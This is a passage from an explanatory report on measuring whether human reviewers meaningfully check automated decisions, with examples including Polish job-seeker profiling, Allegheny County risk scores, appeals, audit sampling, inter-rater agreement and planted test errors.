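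Experiments show why it matters to measure overrides of wrong advice separately. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based only on the case's features, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. An organisation that looked only at the overall share might conclude that explanations had made its reviewers better at catching errors.

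These measures aren't a settled standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes them as one of three main approaches and notes that research on whether the approaches are valid across fields is still limited. The measures also require more data than signal detection theory does. A live log lacks the correct answer, which planted cases or blind second decisions can help to supply. It also normally lacks the reviewer's initial judgement, because the reviewer sees the output from the start.

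### Poland's 0.58%

The Polish employment offices' algorithm had a very low override rate, and there is good evidence that accuracy was not the only reason. The algorithm scored job seekers on 24 questions. About one in three fell into the third category, or profile, which excluded them from most forms of help. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite ministry figures showing that counsellors changed the profile in only 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once. A counsellor who changed a single profile counts towards the 49.3%, so that figure is compatible with very few changes and doesn't show widespread resistance. There were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014, so if each person was profiled once, 0.58% amounts to about 1.4 changes per counsellor.

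Many local job centres were dissatisfied with the profiling algorithm despite an agreement rate of over 99%. In an official evaluation, 44% of them called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% thought the system should change, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the government's decision to scrap the system.

Changing a profile was more trouble than accepting it. The counsellor had to spend time typing a justification that the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a warning that it registered all changes. An adviser quoted in the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft recalled a trainer telling staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". Staff were also short of time. In 2015, 69% of profiling interviews took four minutes or less.

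We can't tell from these reasons how many profiles were wrong, and "employment potential" is hard to verify. But as in the example office, we can put an upper limit on the share of wrong profiles that counsellors corrected. If just 5% of the profiles were wrong, counsellors corrected at most 12% of those by overriding them.

The override rate also missed some of the counsellors' influence. The questionnaire had no answer for homelessness, so some counsellors ticked whichever option seemed closest. Others made sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile regardless of the automated score. If a counsellor did this by choosing suitable answers, the log would show an accepted output even though a person had effectively made the decision. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe a wider practice of working around the system without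 openly correcting it. Such workarounds are human involvement but not necessarily a safeguard, since the third profile gave homeless people almost no help.

### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

Call workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that shows them a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault then gave the tool some wrong inputs, so some families' displayed scores were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a study of 11,802 referrals, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores with the correct inputs and compared both sets of scores with the workers' decisions.

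The tool labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory screen-in", which meant that a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. Workers overrode this label and did not investigate in 34% of all labelled cases, and in 43% of the cases that were wrongly labelled because of the fault.

The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had underestimated and about 30% of the others. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range. When the displayed score was too high, the researchers found no such clear pattern outside the highest-risk group.

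A single overall rate would not have shown the tool's influence. Workers investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. Among cases whose correct score qualified them for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

This is encouraging evidence from real decisions by trained staff, but a "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the tool would have calculated with correct inputs, and such a score can still be right about the child. Some of the pattern would also appear if workers had ignored the tool. The correct score summarises a family's history, which workers could look up themselves, so their own judgement would follow the correct score more closely than the faulty one. However, the shift after the tool's introduction suggests that they did not ignore it completely.

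The researchers believe it helped that the workers still had access to the underlying records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A reviewer who sees only the score, or who has never worked without it, may do worse.

Other findings are less favourable. In an experiment described in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), people were less likely to adjust recommendations when the errors were larger, and the adjustments they did make tended to be smaller. In *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. Agreement with a middling score may therefore be a coincidence.

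Other organisations can copy the method used in Allegheny County. If an organisation discovers that a fault affected some of its past outputs, it can recalculate them and compare the override rate for outputs the fault changed with the rate for similar outputs it left unchanged. If the two rates are the same, the reviewers probably did not notice the errors.

### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

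Anthropic, an American AI company, has published approval rates for a very different kind of review. Its coding agent, Claude Code, writes and runs software, and in manual mode it asks the user for permission before it acts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users approve prompts reflexively. The rate alone doesn't establish this because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Users may also reject a plan that contains no error because they prefer another approach.

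A test with a known answer further supports the suspicion. A research vendor replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less at stake than ordinary users, because they weren't working on their own projects.

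Experienced users of AI agents rely on full automatic approval more often than new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users turn on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share grows with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with around ten sessions interrupt the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%.

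Anthropic interprets the figures as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving every action in advance and instead let the agent work, stepping in when necessary. Under this interpretation, they are less careless than their approvals alone suggest. That is plausible, but the interruption rate, like the override rate, doesn't show how many interventions were needed or how many errors passed unnoticed. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks.

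The strategy suits coding better than decisions about people. A programmer can often stop the agent and undo its work, but a refused benefit or a dismissal can harm someone as soon as it takes effect.

### What appeals add

Appeals can reveal errors that both the system and the reviewer missed, because the person affected often knows facts that are not in the file and has a strong reason to point them out. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens advises organisations to track and follow up complaints, objections and requests for human intervention.

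Appeals could even distinguish the two versions of the example office. Suppose half of the wrong final decisions are refusals, 10% of those refusals are appealed, and 70% of those appeals succeed. The first version would then have about five successful appeals a month and the second about fifteen. An office that noticed the difference would have reason to investigate. But the five successful appeals in the first version come from a month with 138 wrong decisions, so an office that used successful appeals as its count of errors would badly underestimate them.

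The most systematic gap is that people rarely appeal against mistakes in their favour. If a reviewer approves a payment to someone who isn't entitled to it, the recipient has little reason to complain. Others lack the time to appeal or don't know that a decision exists. Some of the unemployed people Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska interviewed did not know which profile they had. They also had no procedure for appealing against it, although AlgorithmWatch reports that many people complained through administrative law.

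An appeal can also repeat the original mistake, as happened with Nick van Terheyden's blood test. If he had stopped after his first appeal to Cigna, the company would have counted the refusal as correct in its statistics.

The success rate of appeals does not measure the error rate of all decisions either, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If 70% of appeals succeed, it does not follow that 70% of all decisions are wrong. A low number of appeals is as ambiguous as a low override rate, since an office can reduce appeals by making better decisions or by making it harder to appeal.

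## How are reviewed cases sampled and judged?

Appeals reveal some wrong decisions, but they are a poor guide to reviewers' usual work because the people affected choose which decisions to appeal. To learn how well its reviewers work in general, an organisation has to select completed cases itself and have a case auditor examine them. The auditor judges both how the reviewer handled the case and whether the decision was right. Few organisations have the resources to re-examine every case, so the auditor works from a sample.

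### Which cases belong on the list

The first step is to list every case that reviewers signed off during the period, including those where they accepted the system output. An office that checked only the overrides, because they are few and look riskier, would find none of the system errors that its reviewers accepted. The EDPS checklist calls for analysis of all overrides but only a sample of the decision logs.

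An incomplete list of cases can leave out most decisions, as it did in American disability benefits. People whose claim fails can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge and, if they lose again, appeal to the Appeals Council of the Social Security Administration (SSA). The SSA gives each judge an "agree rate", which is the share of appealed decisions that the Council leaves standing. The national rate was 88% in June 2016, above the goal of 85%. But the SSA Office of the Inspector General calculated in *Oversight of Administrative Law Judge Decisional Quality* (2017) that the measure covered only about 23% of the cases judges had closed. It left out favourable decisions and refusals that nobody appealed.

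The gap was widest for judges who approved the most claims. The Council had reviewed 167 of 546 cases from a judge who approved 40% of claims, but only 25 of 505 from one who approved 87%. If the second judge had approved claims carelessly, the agree rate would hardly have changed. These judges decided claims themselves instead of reviewing a system's outputs, but an office that audited only appealed cases would have the same problem.

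The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had earlier recommended in *SSA Disability Decision Making* (2003) that the SSA add appealed cases to its quality reviews of judges' decisions.

### Dividing the list and drawing the sample

The next step is to divide the list by outcome, reviewer, the system's confidence in its output, and the group of people affected. Without this step, the sample can contain very few cases from small groups. If reviewers change 258 of 10,000 outputs, a simple random sample of 150 cases will contain about four overrides, too few to judge their quality.

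Dividing the sample by every factor at once doesn't work either. Two outcomes, twenty reviewers, three confidence levels and four groups of applicants make 480 combinations, so a sample of 150 cases would leave most of them empty. A practical compromise is to fix the number of cases in each category for the one or two factors that matter most, such as whether the reviewer agreed with or overrode the automated decision, and then check that no reviewer or applicant group is badly underrepresented.

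If the auditor samples some groups more heavily than others, the overall estimate has to correct for it. Suppose the auditor reads 150 agreements and finds 60 poor reviews (40%), then reads 50 overrides and finds five (10%). Adding these together gives 65 poor reviews in 200 cases, or 32.5%. But agreements make up 97.42% of the office's work and overrides only 2.58%, so the right estimate is

0.9742 × 40% + 0.0258 × 10% = 39.2%

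Within each group, the auditor should draw one part of the sample at random, preferably by software and after the reviewers have signed off, so that neither managers nor reviewers can influence the choice. Only this part can be used to make estimates about the whole office.

The auditor picks the other part on purpose, to find out what goes wrong and why. Good candidates are the fastest sign-offs, cases where the system's score was close to the cut-off, and cases that led to complaints. If 24 of the 30 fastest sign-offs are poor reviews, the office has a problem worth investigating, but it can't conclude that 80% of all its reviews are poor.

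The SSA keeps these two purposes apart when it checks the first decisions on disability claims, most of which state agencies make. According to SSA's *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026), it uses quality assurance reviews to calculate how accurate each state's decisions are. The law also requires it to review at least half of most kinds of approval before they take effect, and it uses a predictive model to choose the approvals most likely to be wrong. It uses another model to pick refusals that are likely to contain errors. State agencies must correct any errors found in these refusals, but the errors don't count against their accuracy figures. This is right, because counting errors from cases picked as likely to be wrong would make a state's decisions look less accurate than they are.

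The SSA's targeted reviews favour the benefit funds over applicants. Congress requires the SSA to review approvals but lets it decide whether to carry out targeted reviews of refusals. An organisation that designs its own sample can easily introduce the same imbalance by looking hardest for the errors that cost it money.

### What a sample size can support

Suppose a case auditor draws 150 agreements at random from the example office and works out the right decision in each. Where reviewers detect 80% of errors, the month's 9,742 agreements include 40 missed errors. The probability that the sample contains none of them is

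(1 − 40/9,742)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.54

When reviewers detect only 10% of errors, they miss 180, and the probability of finding none of those missed errors falls to about 0.06. Finding none is therefore some evidence of good review, because this result is about nine times as likely in the better office.

Finding no missed errors in a random sample of 150 cases where the reviewer agreed with the system is not strong evidence that reviewers catch errors. The usual 95% upper limit on the share of missed errors among all such cases is then about 2%, which in this office is about 193 cases. The system made only 200 errors in total, so a manager who reports "150 cases checked, no errors found" has not ruled out that reviewers miss almost all of them.

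Measuring poor review takes fewer cases than measuring wrong outcomes, because poor review is much more common. A reviewer who skims 40% of the files skims thousands of correct outputs along with a few wrong ones, and the case auditor can recognise the skimming in either. If 12 of 30 randomly chosen reviews are poor, the 95% interval for the rate across the whole office runs from about 25% to 58%, which is enough to show that the office has a serious problem.

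The same 30 cases could not show whether a new procedure had reduced poor review from 45% to 35%. With 48 poor reviews in 120 cases, the interval narrows to about 32% to 49%, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many cases. These intervals also apply only if the cases come from across the office. If all 30 came from three of the twenty reviewers, the result would mainly reflect the work of those three.

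The EDPS checklist recommends a defined sample rate and gives "10% of the total" as an example. In the example office, 10% of the agreements is about 974 cases. The auditor would expect to find four missed errors in the better version of the office and 18 in the worse one. They would estimate a monthly total of 10 to 100 missed errors if they found four, and 110 to 280 if they found 18. A 10% sample would therefore usually be enough to tell the two versions apart.

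However, that is a result of the office's size. In an office with 300 cases a month, 10% is 30 cases, with all the uncertainty described above. In an agency with a million cases, it is 100,000, far more than any of these questions requires. The precision of an estimate depends mostly on how many cases the auditor reads and hardly at all on their share of the total. An organisation should therefore decide what it wants to find out, work out how many cases that requires, and treat 10% only as an example.

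The 10% sample is also much less informative about individual reviewers. It would include about 50 cases per reviewer, enough for a rough estimate of how many of that person's reviews are poor. But in the better version of the office, each reviewer misses about two errors a month, and the sample has an 81% chance of containing neither. The SSA had the same difficulty with its judges. It reviewed some of their approvals before payment, but its Office of the Inspector General noted that these reviews were too few to measure the quality of any one judge.

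ICO's *Human review*, part of the British regulator's audit guidance, expects organisations that test a system's outputs to document the sampling method and size, the target accuracy and the acceptable tolerance. Audits of reviewers would benefit from the same rule, because a manager who sets the tolerance after seeing the results can choose one that the office meets.

### Reading the file before the decision

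The case auditor should first read the file as it stood on the day of the review, without the system output or the reviewer's decision, and write down what they would decide and which evidence matters most. An organisation can also use this blind second decision to measure detection. An auditor who starts from the finished decision may look for reasons to accept it, just as a reviewer may when starting from the system output.

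Radiology offers some evidence that it matters whether reviewers can see the original decision. In many hospitals, radiologists check a sample of their colleagues' reports. For *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans* (2015), eight neuroradiologists read 119 randomly selected scans, with two blind readings of each. The readings contained contradictory findings in 15.1% of cases, and discrepancies were more common than peer-review programmes report. Peer reviewers who can see the original report may go along with it. They may also count only serious disagreements or avoid criticising colleagues, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from seeing the report.

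The agree rate for American judges has a related weakness. The Appeals Council asks whether substantial evidence supported the decision and whether the judge made a legal error or abused their discretion. A decision can pass that test even if the Council would have decided the claim differently, so the 88% rate doesn't mean that a second person starting from the file would have reached the same result 88% of the time.

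### Scoring the review

After recording a view, the case auditor opens the decision and scores the review on a written rubric. Three questions cover most of what a file can reveal:

- Did the reviewer consult evidence beyond the system output?
- Did the reviewer address the evidence against the output?
- Are the reasons specific to this case?

The auditor scores each question 0 for no, 1 for partly and 2 for yes. If the file contains no evidence against the output, the second question gets no score, because easy cases would otherwise earn full marks for a difficulty the reviewer never faced. A review counts as poor if it scores 0 on either of the first two questions. A low score on the third is only a reason to look closer, because some people examine a case carefully but write badly.

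The first two questions resemble a condition in the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* that the person must not give the tool's recommendation disproportionate weight and must be able to take the relevant data into account. The ICO also requires the person to have authority to change the decision and enough training to disagree with the tool. Authority and training are hard to judge from a file, so the auditor has to ask about them.

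Auditors need adequate records to judge reviewed cases. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) accepts signing off a document or closing a ticket as enough for many uses of AI, and makes audits of the review log optional. That is reasonable for the low-risk internal documents in its example, and it asks for more detail in higher-risk uses. But if an office applied the same standard to decisions about people, the case auditor would know only who signed off and when, and could not score the review.

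### One case through the rubric

Suppose a woman applies for a rent subsidy open to people earning up to €2,000 a month. The scheme's rules don't count one-off payments as income. Her last three payslips show €1,800, €1,800 and €2,850, and the system averages them to €2,150 and proposes a refusal. But the third payslip includes €1,050 in back pay from the previous year. Without it, her income is €1,800 every month and she qualifies.

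The case auditor reads the payslips, notices the back pay and writes "grant". Then the auditor opens the decision and finds that the reviewer approved the refusal.

| Question | What the case auditor finds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence beyond the output? | The reviewer saw the income figure on the summary screen but did not open the payslips | 0 |
| Contrary evidence addressed? | The reviewer's note does not mention the back pay | 0 |
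| Reasons specific to the case? | "Income of €2,150 exceeds the limit of €2,000" | 1 |

The reasons earn one point because they include the applicant's own figure. But the reviewer could have copied that figure from the system output, so the third question shouldn't decide the result alone.

If the extra €1,050 had been regular overtime, which the scheme does count, the refusal would be right and there would be no contrary evidence to address. But the review would be just as poor, because the reviewer still wouldn't have opened the payslips. An office that checked only outcomes would record this case as a success.

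Social Security's records also show that a flawed decision and a wrong outcome are different things. When the Appeals Council finds a serious flaw, it usually sends the case back for a new decision. The Inspector General followed 50 such cases from 2015. Judges reversed the original result in 21, refused the claim again in 22 and dismissed seven. So in more than half, the claimant still did not win. (A judge may be reluctant to reverse a colleague or an earlier decision of their own, which would make the first decisions look better than they were.)

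### Asking the reviewer to reconstruct the decision

In the last step, the auditor interviews the reviewer, who goes through the case again and explains the decision. The auditor opens the file as the reviewer saw it, without revealing the score, and asks what the reviewer looked at, what counted against the output, and what would have led them to change it.

In the rent subsidy case, the reviewer might say she skipped the payslips because she thought the software had already removed one-off payments. A reminder to pay attention would not correct that misunderstanding of the system. She might instead say she read a paper copy, in which case the first score was too low. Or she might say she noticed the back pay, but her manager questions every override. That would be a problem of authority, which the written record alone would probably not have revealed.

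Auditors should interview reviewers within a few days of the decision. A reviewer who handles 25 cases a day will have signed off 250 more after ten working days and may have forgotten the sampled case. When people can't remember why they made a decision, they often construct a plausible reason from the file and believe it. The auditor should therefore compare the reviewer's account with the access log and not treat a fluent explanation as proof that the reviewer had it in mind at the time.

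The interview also lets the reviewer learn from the audit. Of the 50 cases the Inspector General followed, 26 went to a different judge, which could leave the original judge unaware of the error.

### When case auditors disagree

Two case auditors can read the same review and score it differently. The simplest measure of their consistency is the share of cases on which they agree, but some of that agreement would occur even if both scored at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

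κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each auditor uses each score. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose two auditors score the same 100 reviews. Both call 50 adequate and 20 poor, and they disagree about the other 30, with each calling 15 of those poor. Each auditor has then called 65 reviews adequate and 35 poor. Observed agreement is 0.70 and chance agreement is 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545, so kappa is 0.155/0.455, or about 0.34. Most of the 70% agreement could therefore have come from chance.

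Percent agreement and kappa differ even more when one answer is rare. Suppose two auditors judge whether 100 outcomes are right, and each calls two wrong, but not the same two. They agree on 96 cases, yet kappa is slightly below zero because they never agreed on an error. An organisation should therefore report both numbers, along with how often each auditor gave each score.

In RADPEER, radiology's best-known peer-review programme, radiologists score their colleagues' earlier readings. The American College of Radiology runs the programme. On the original scale from 2002, 1 meant agreement, 2 a difficult diagnosis that few would be expected to make, 3 a diagnosis that "should be made most of the time", and 4 one that should be made almost every time. Scores of 3 and 4 led to an internal review. Goldberg-Stein, writing in the college's journal, criticised the score of 3 because it did not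 separate a mistake from a possible difference of opinion.

Bender and colleagues tested the scale's reliability in *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012). They took 25 cases with known discrepancies, removed the original reports and the radiologists' names, and gave 21 specialists a description of each discrepancy to score. Kappa was 0.11, according to Health Imaging, and rose only to 0.20 when the researchers merged the four scores into two. They concluded that the scoring system "has little worth".

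All 25 cases were already in dispute, and the specialists would probably have agreed more often about ordinary ones. But disputed cases are where an audit score matters. The result also shows that professional expertise alone does not make people score each other consistently. Scores for reviewers of automated decisions could be more consistent, because it is easier to judge whether someone opened a payslip than whether a colleague should have seen a faint shadow. Judging whether the reviewer "addressed" the contrary evidence is closer to the radiologists' problem.

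Inconsistent scoring also makes reviewers look more alike than they are. Suppose an auditor overlooks 30% of poor reviews and wrongly marks 15% of adequate ones as poor. A reviewer who does 10% of reviews poorly will appear to do about 21% poorly, and one who does 40% poorly will appear to do 37% poorly. The difference between them shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 16.

Two auditors can score some of the cases independently, discuss their disagreements and rewrite the definitions that caused them. Definitions should refer to something concrete. In *Second-Opinion Subspecialty Consultations in Musculoskeletal Radiology*, two readers compared pairs of reports on a five-point scale and classed a difference as clinically important if it was likely to change the patient's treatment. They found clinically important differences in 610 of the 2,326 pairs (26.2%). An office could similarly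 define contrary evidence as any fact that, if true, would change the decision or the amount paid.

### Hindsight and written reasons

A case auditor who knows how a case ended may judge the review unfairly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. If the auditor knows that the woman in the rent subsidy case won on appeal because of the back pay, the line on the payslip will seem impossible to miss. The auditor should therefore see only what the reviewer could see at the time. An auditor who receives a folder of complaints already knows that something may have gone wrong. Mixing the complaints with the random cases, without labels, avoids this.

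Written reasons don't always show that a reviewer considered the case. Many offices supply standard sentences such as "I have considered all the evidence and agree with the assessment", and a reviewer can insert one without opening the file. A simple test is whether the same text could appear in another case without anyone noticing. Software can also count how often each reviewer repeats a sentence. But repeated wording doesn't prove that a review was poor. If 40 applicants miss the same deadline, the same sentence may accurately explain all 40 decisions.

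Reasons drafted by a language model are harder to judge, because they can be specific without showing that the reviewer did anything. A model with access to the rent subsidy file could write that the applicant's payslips for April, May and June average €2,150, that this exceeds the limit by €150, and that nothing suggests an exception. An auditor who scored only the text might give it full marks for naming the documents and mentioning possible contrary evidence, even if the reviewer had read neither the payslips nor the draft.

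Reviewers can record the decisive evidence in a few words of their own before they see a model's draft, and the system can log which text came from the model. This is a better safeguard than banning such drafts, which would take a useful tool away from people who examine cases well but write slowly. The first two scores should then depend on the access log, the reviewer's own note and the interview. The access log is still imperfect evidence, since a reviewer can open a document without reading it.

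### Who checks the case auditors?

A case auditor who reports to the manager of the audited team has a reason to be lenient. The best experimental evidence on such conflicts of interest comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat requires certain highly polluting factories to submit yearly reports from private auditors, whom the factories choose and pay. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared these auditors' pollution readings with those an independent agency took at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.

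Under the ordinary system, 29% of the audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often just below it. Factories frequently paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that auditors skipped some measurements, much as a reviewer might sign off on a file without reading it.

The researchers then ran an experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, placing a randomly chosen half under a new system. Each plant in that half had to use a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. The independent agency rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

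False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, and the plants reduced their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from changing the auditors' situation and not simply from finding more honest auditors.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so the effect of the rechecks can't be separated from that of random assignment or central payment. The researchers also found non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments themselves helped. The effect would probably be smaller in an office, because Gujarat's auditors had a strong financial reason to falsify readings and an in-house auditor usually doesn't. Pollution is also easier to measure than the quality of a review. Still, an office can copy much of the design by assigning cases to auditors at random, having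 someone outside the team manage the auditors, and asking a second auditor to score a random fifth of the cases without seeing the first scores. The second scores would also provide the data needed to calculate kappa.

An agency under pressure to decide cases faster may cut back even independent audits. GAO reported that the SSA curtailed two of its five quality reviews of judges' decisions in 2016 because it had reassigned staff to speed up claims.

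### Unread applications in British recruitment

The ICO found a clear pattern of perfunctory review when it examined how British employers use automated recruitment tools, which score applicants' suitability. Most employers believed the tools only supported human decisions, because managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. In *Meaningful human involvement* (2026), the ICO concluded that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. It often saw evidence suggesting that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants.

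In one ICO case study, a tool marks job applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score but concentrates on the green applicants, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red applicants' rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked to confirm them. It reaches the same conclusion in another example, where managers interview the highest-ranked applicants and reject the rest by hand without considering every application.

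An employer could easily miss this pattern by sampling the wrong cases. Suppose 100 people apply, of whom 15 are green, 25 amber and 60 red. If an auditor checks only the people the employer interviewed, the sample will contain mostly green applicants and careful reviews. The auditor needs to sample each colour separately to discover that reviewers took less care with low-scoring applicants. The auditor also has to sample applicants instead of vacancies, because a reviewer filling one vacancy can give the successful applicant a substantive review and reject dozens of others with barely a look.

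The ICO doesn't report what share of low-scoring applicants went unread. It cites a survey by a vendor, the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals said they automated rejections entirely, but that figure concerns rejections with no human review.

### Dutch government risk selection

Dutch public bodies use automated tools to select which applications, taxpayers or businesses their staff examine. The evidence about what staff then do is weaker than the British evidence because it comes mainly from the organisations' own accounts. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's briefing note *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) relied on an information request and conversations when it criticised the tax administration in 2025. The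 AP could not establish from these whether the administration complied with Article 22 of the GDPR, so it remains unclear how well staff examined the cases.

A wider study, *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025), also did not check how staff used automated risk-selection tools in practice. The researchers sent a questionnaire to 86 public service organisations, received 36 complete responses, and held group discussions with eleven organisations. Nearly all of those they spoke to described human intervention as a given. The researchers call their survey findings indicative because of the low response.

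Some participants doubted their own safeguards. One said that human intervention can be no more than initialling a decision, in which case the official still does what the computer decided. Another said that staff received no explanation of what the system had done, and that their process fell just short of the AP's standard.

Many of the organisations argued that being selected by the system doesn't affect how an official handles a file. In one example, an inspector receives a case from the system, reads the records, visits the person's home and imposes a fine only after establishing a violation. This review is more convincing than a click on a screen because the inspector gathers a lot of evidence that wasn't in the system. But the inspector knows that the system flagged the person as suspicious, and may interpret ambiguous evidence accordingly.

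A few organisations had taken precautions against this. One mixed randomly chosen clients into the list and did not tell its advisers which clients these were or what anyone's score was. Another explained that officials who see only violators start to believe that people in general tend to break the rules. Random cases also help an audit by showing how often officials find problems among people the system did not flag.

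The tax administration has since drawn up a plan to test its selection tools and intends to finish testing the riskiest by 31 December 2026. A central team will check samples of these tests to see whether departments answer the questions and weigh the answers in the same way, which is a sensible response to the problem that kappa measures. The regulator, the AP, welcomed the plan in its *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten* but questioned the plan's definition of meaningful human intervention, which relied heavily on whether an official can judge that a selection was justified. The AP also wants officials to understand broadly how the tool reached its result and to consider individual circumstances.

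The AP expects the tests to establish whether human intervention is meaningful. The tests can establish whether officials have the information and authority to correct a wrong selection. Testers would also have to examine a sample of individual files to find out whether officials use that information and authority.

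## Do planted errors and blind second decisions reveal inattention?

A case auditor who reads finished files will find few wrong system outputs, because most outputs are right. An organisation can therefore plant errors by taking a case whose right answer it knows, attaching a wrong output and adding the case to a reviewer's ordinary work unannounced. A reviewer who corrects the output very probably examined the case. One who approves it either did not examine it properly or lacked the knowledge or authority to change it.

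The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens's draft suggests that organisations use "mystery shopping", repeatedly introducing misleading data or outputs to check whether reviewers detect them. The EDPS checklist recommends regular "red team" injections of anomalies, provided they do not harm reviewers' performance or affect individuals. The EDPS's 2025 paper cites airport security as a working example.

### Weapons projected onto real luggage

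Many airports plant errors using threat image projection. Software superimposes a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife on the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fictional item.

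In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed almost 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners had seen over four years at one European airport. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who spotted more projected images also did better in the covert tests, with almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item for each standard deviation increase in score. This is good evidence that planted errors measure the ability to detect real ones, although an earlier study found such a link in one dataset but not in another.

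The screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the projected images. Similarly, office reviewers who catch 90% of planted errors will probably catch less than 90% of real ones.

One reason for the gap may be that some projected images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 such images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray, but 8% for bags. The screeners had been trained to look for these flaws, and when asked for a general impression they called only 14% of the images artificial. Even so, a screener who learns to spot bad editing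 can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

It's less clear that projected images make screeners more vigilant. The EDPS paper says the images' unpredictability "prevents complacency", but the airport study had no comparison group of screeners who worked without them. The average score rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport was replacing as few as 10% of the images a year.

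### Planting an error in an office

The rent subsidy case from the previous section would make a good planted case. The office copies the file, changes the applicant's name and identity number, and keeps the three payslips and the system's proposal to refuse. The right decision is to grant the subsidy, because the third payslip includes back pay.

Before using the case, the office should give the file, without the system's output, to two experienced officials. If they don't both decide to grant, the evidence may be too ambiguous for a fair test.

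The Dutch draft mentions both misleading outputs and misleading data, which test different things. Attaching a wrong output to an intact file tests whether the reviewer compares the output with the evidence. False data are a fair test only if something else in the file contradicts them. For example, an office could overstate the income on the application form but leave the payslips unchanged. If it altered the payslips as well, even a perfect reviewer would approve the refusal.

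The planted errors should include wrongful grants as well as wrongful refusals. They should also cover the different ways the system goes wrong, such as misreading a document, using outdated information or overlooking an exception. If the office sends its reviewers unflagged cases, some planted cases should be ones the system ought to have flagged.

Planted errors test only whether a reviewer catches wrong decisions, so a reviewer who overrides anything that looks odd can get a perfect score. To catch this, the office can also plant the version of the case in which the extra money is regular overtime and the refusal is correct. A reviewer who overrides both refusals has noticed the large payslip without reading what the money was for.

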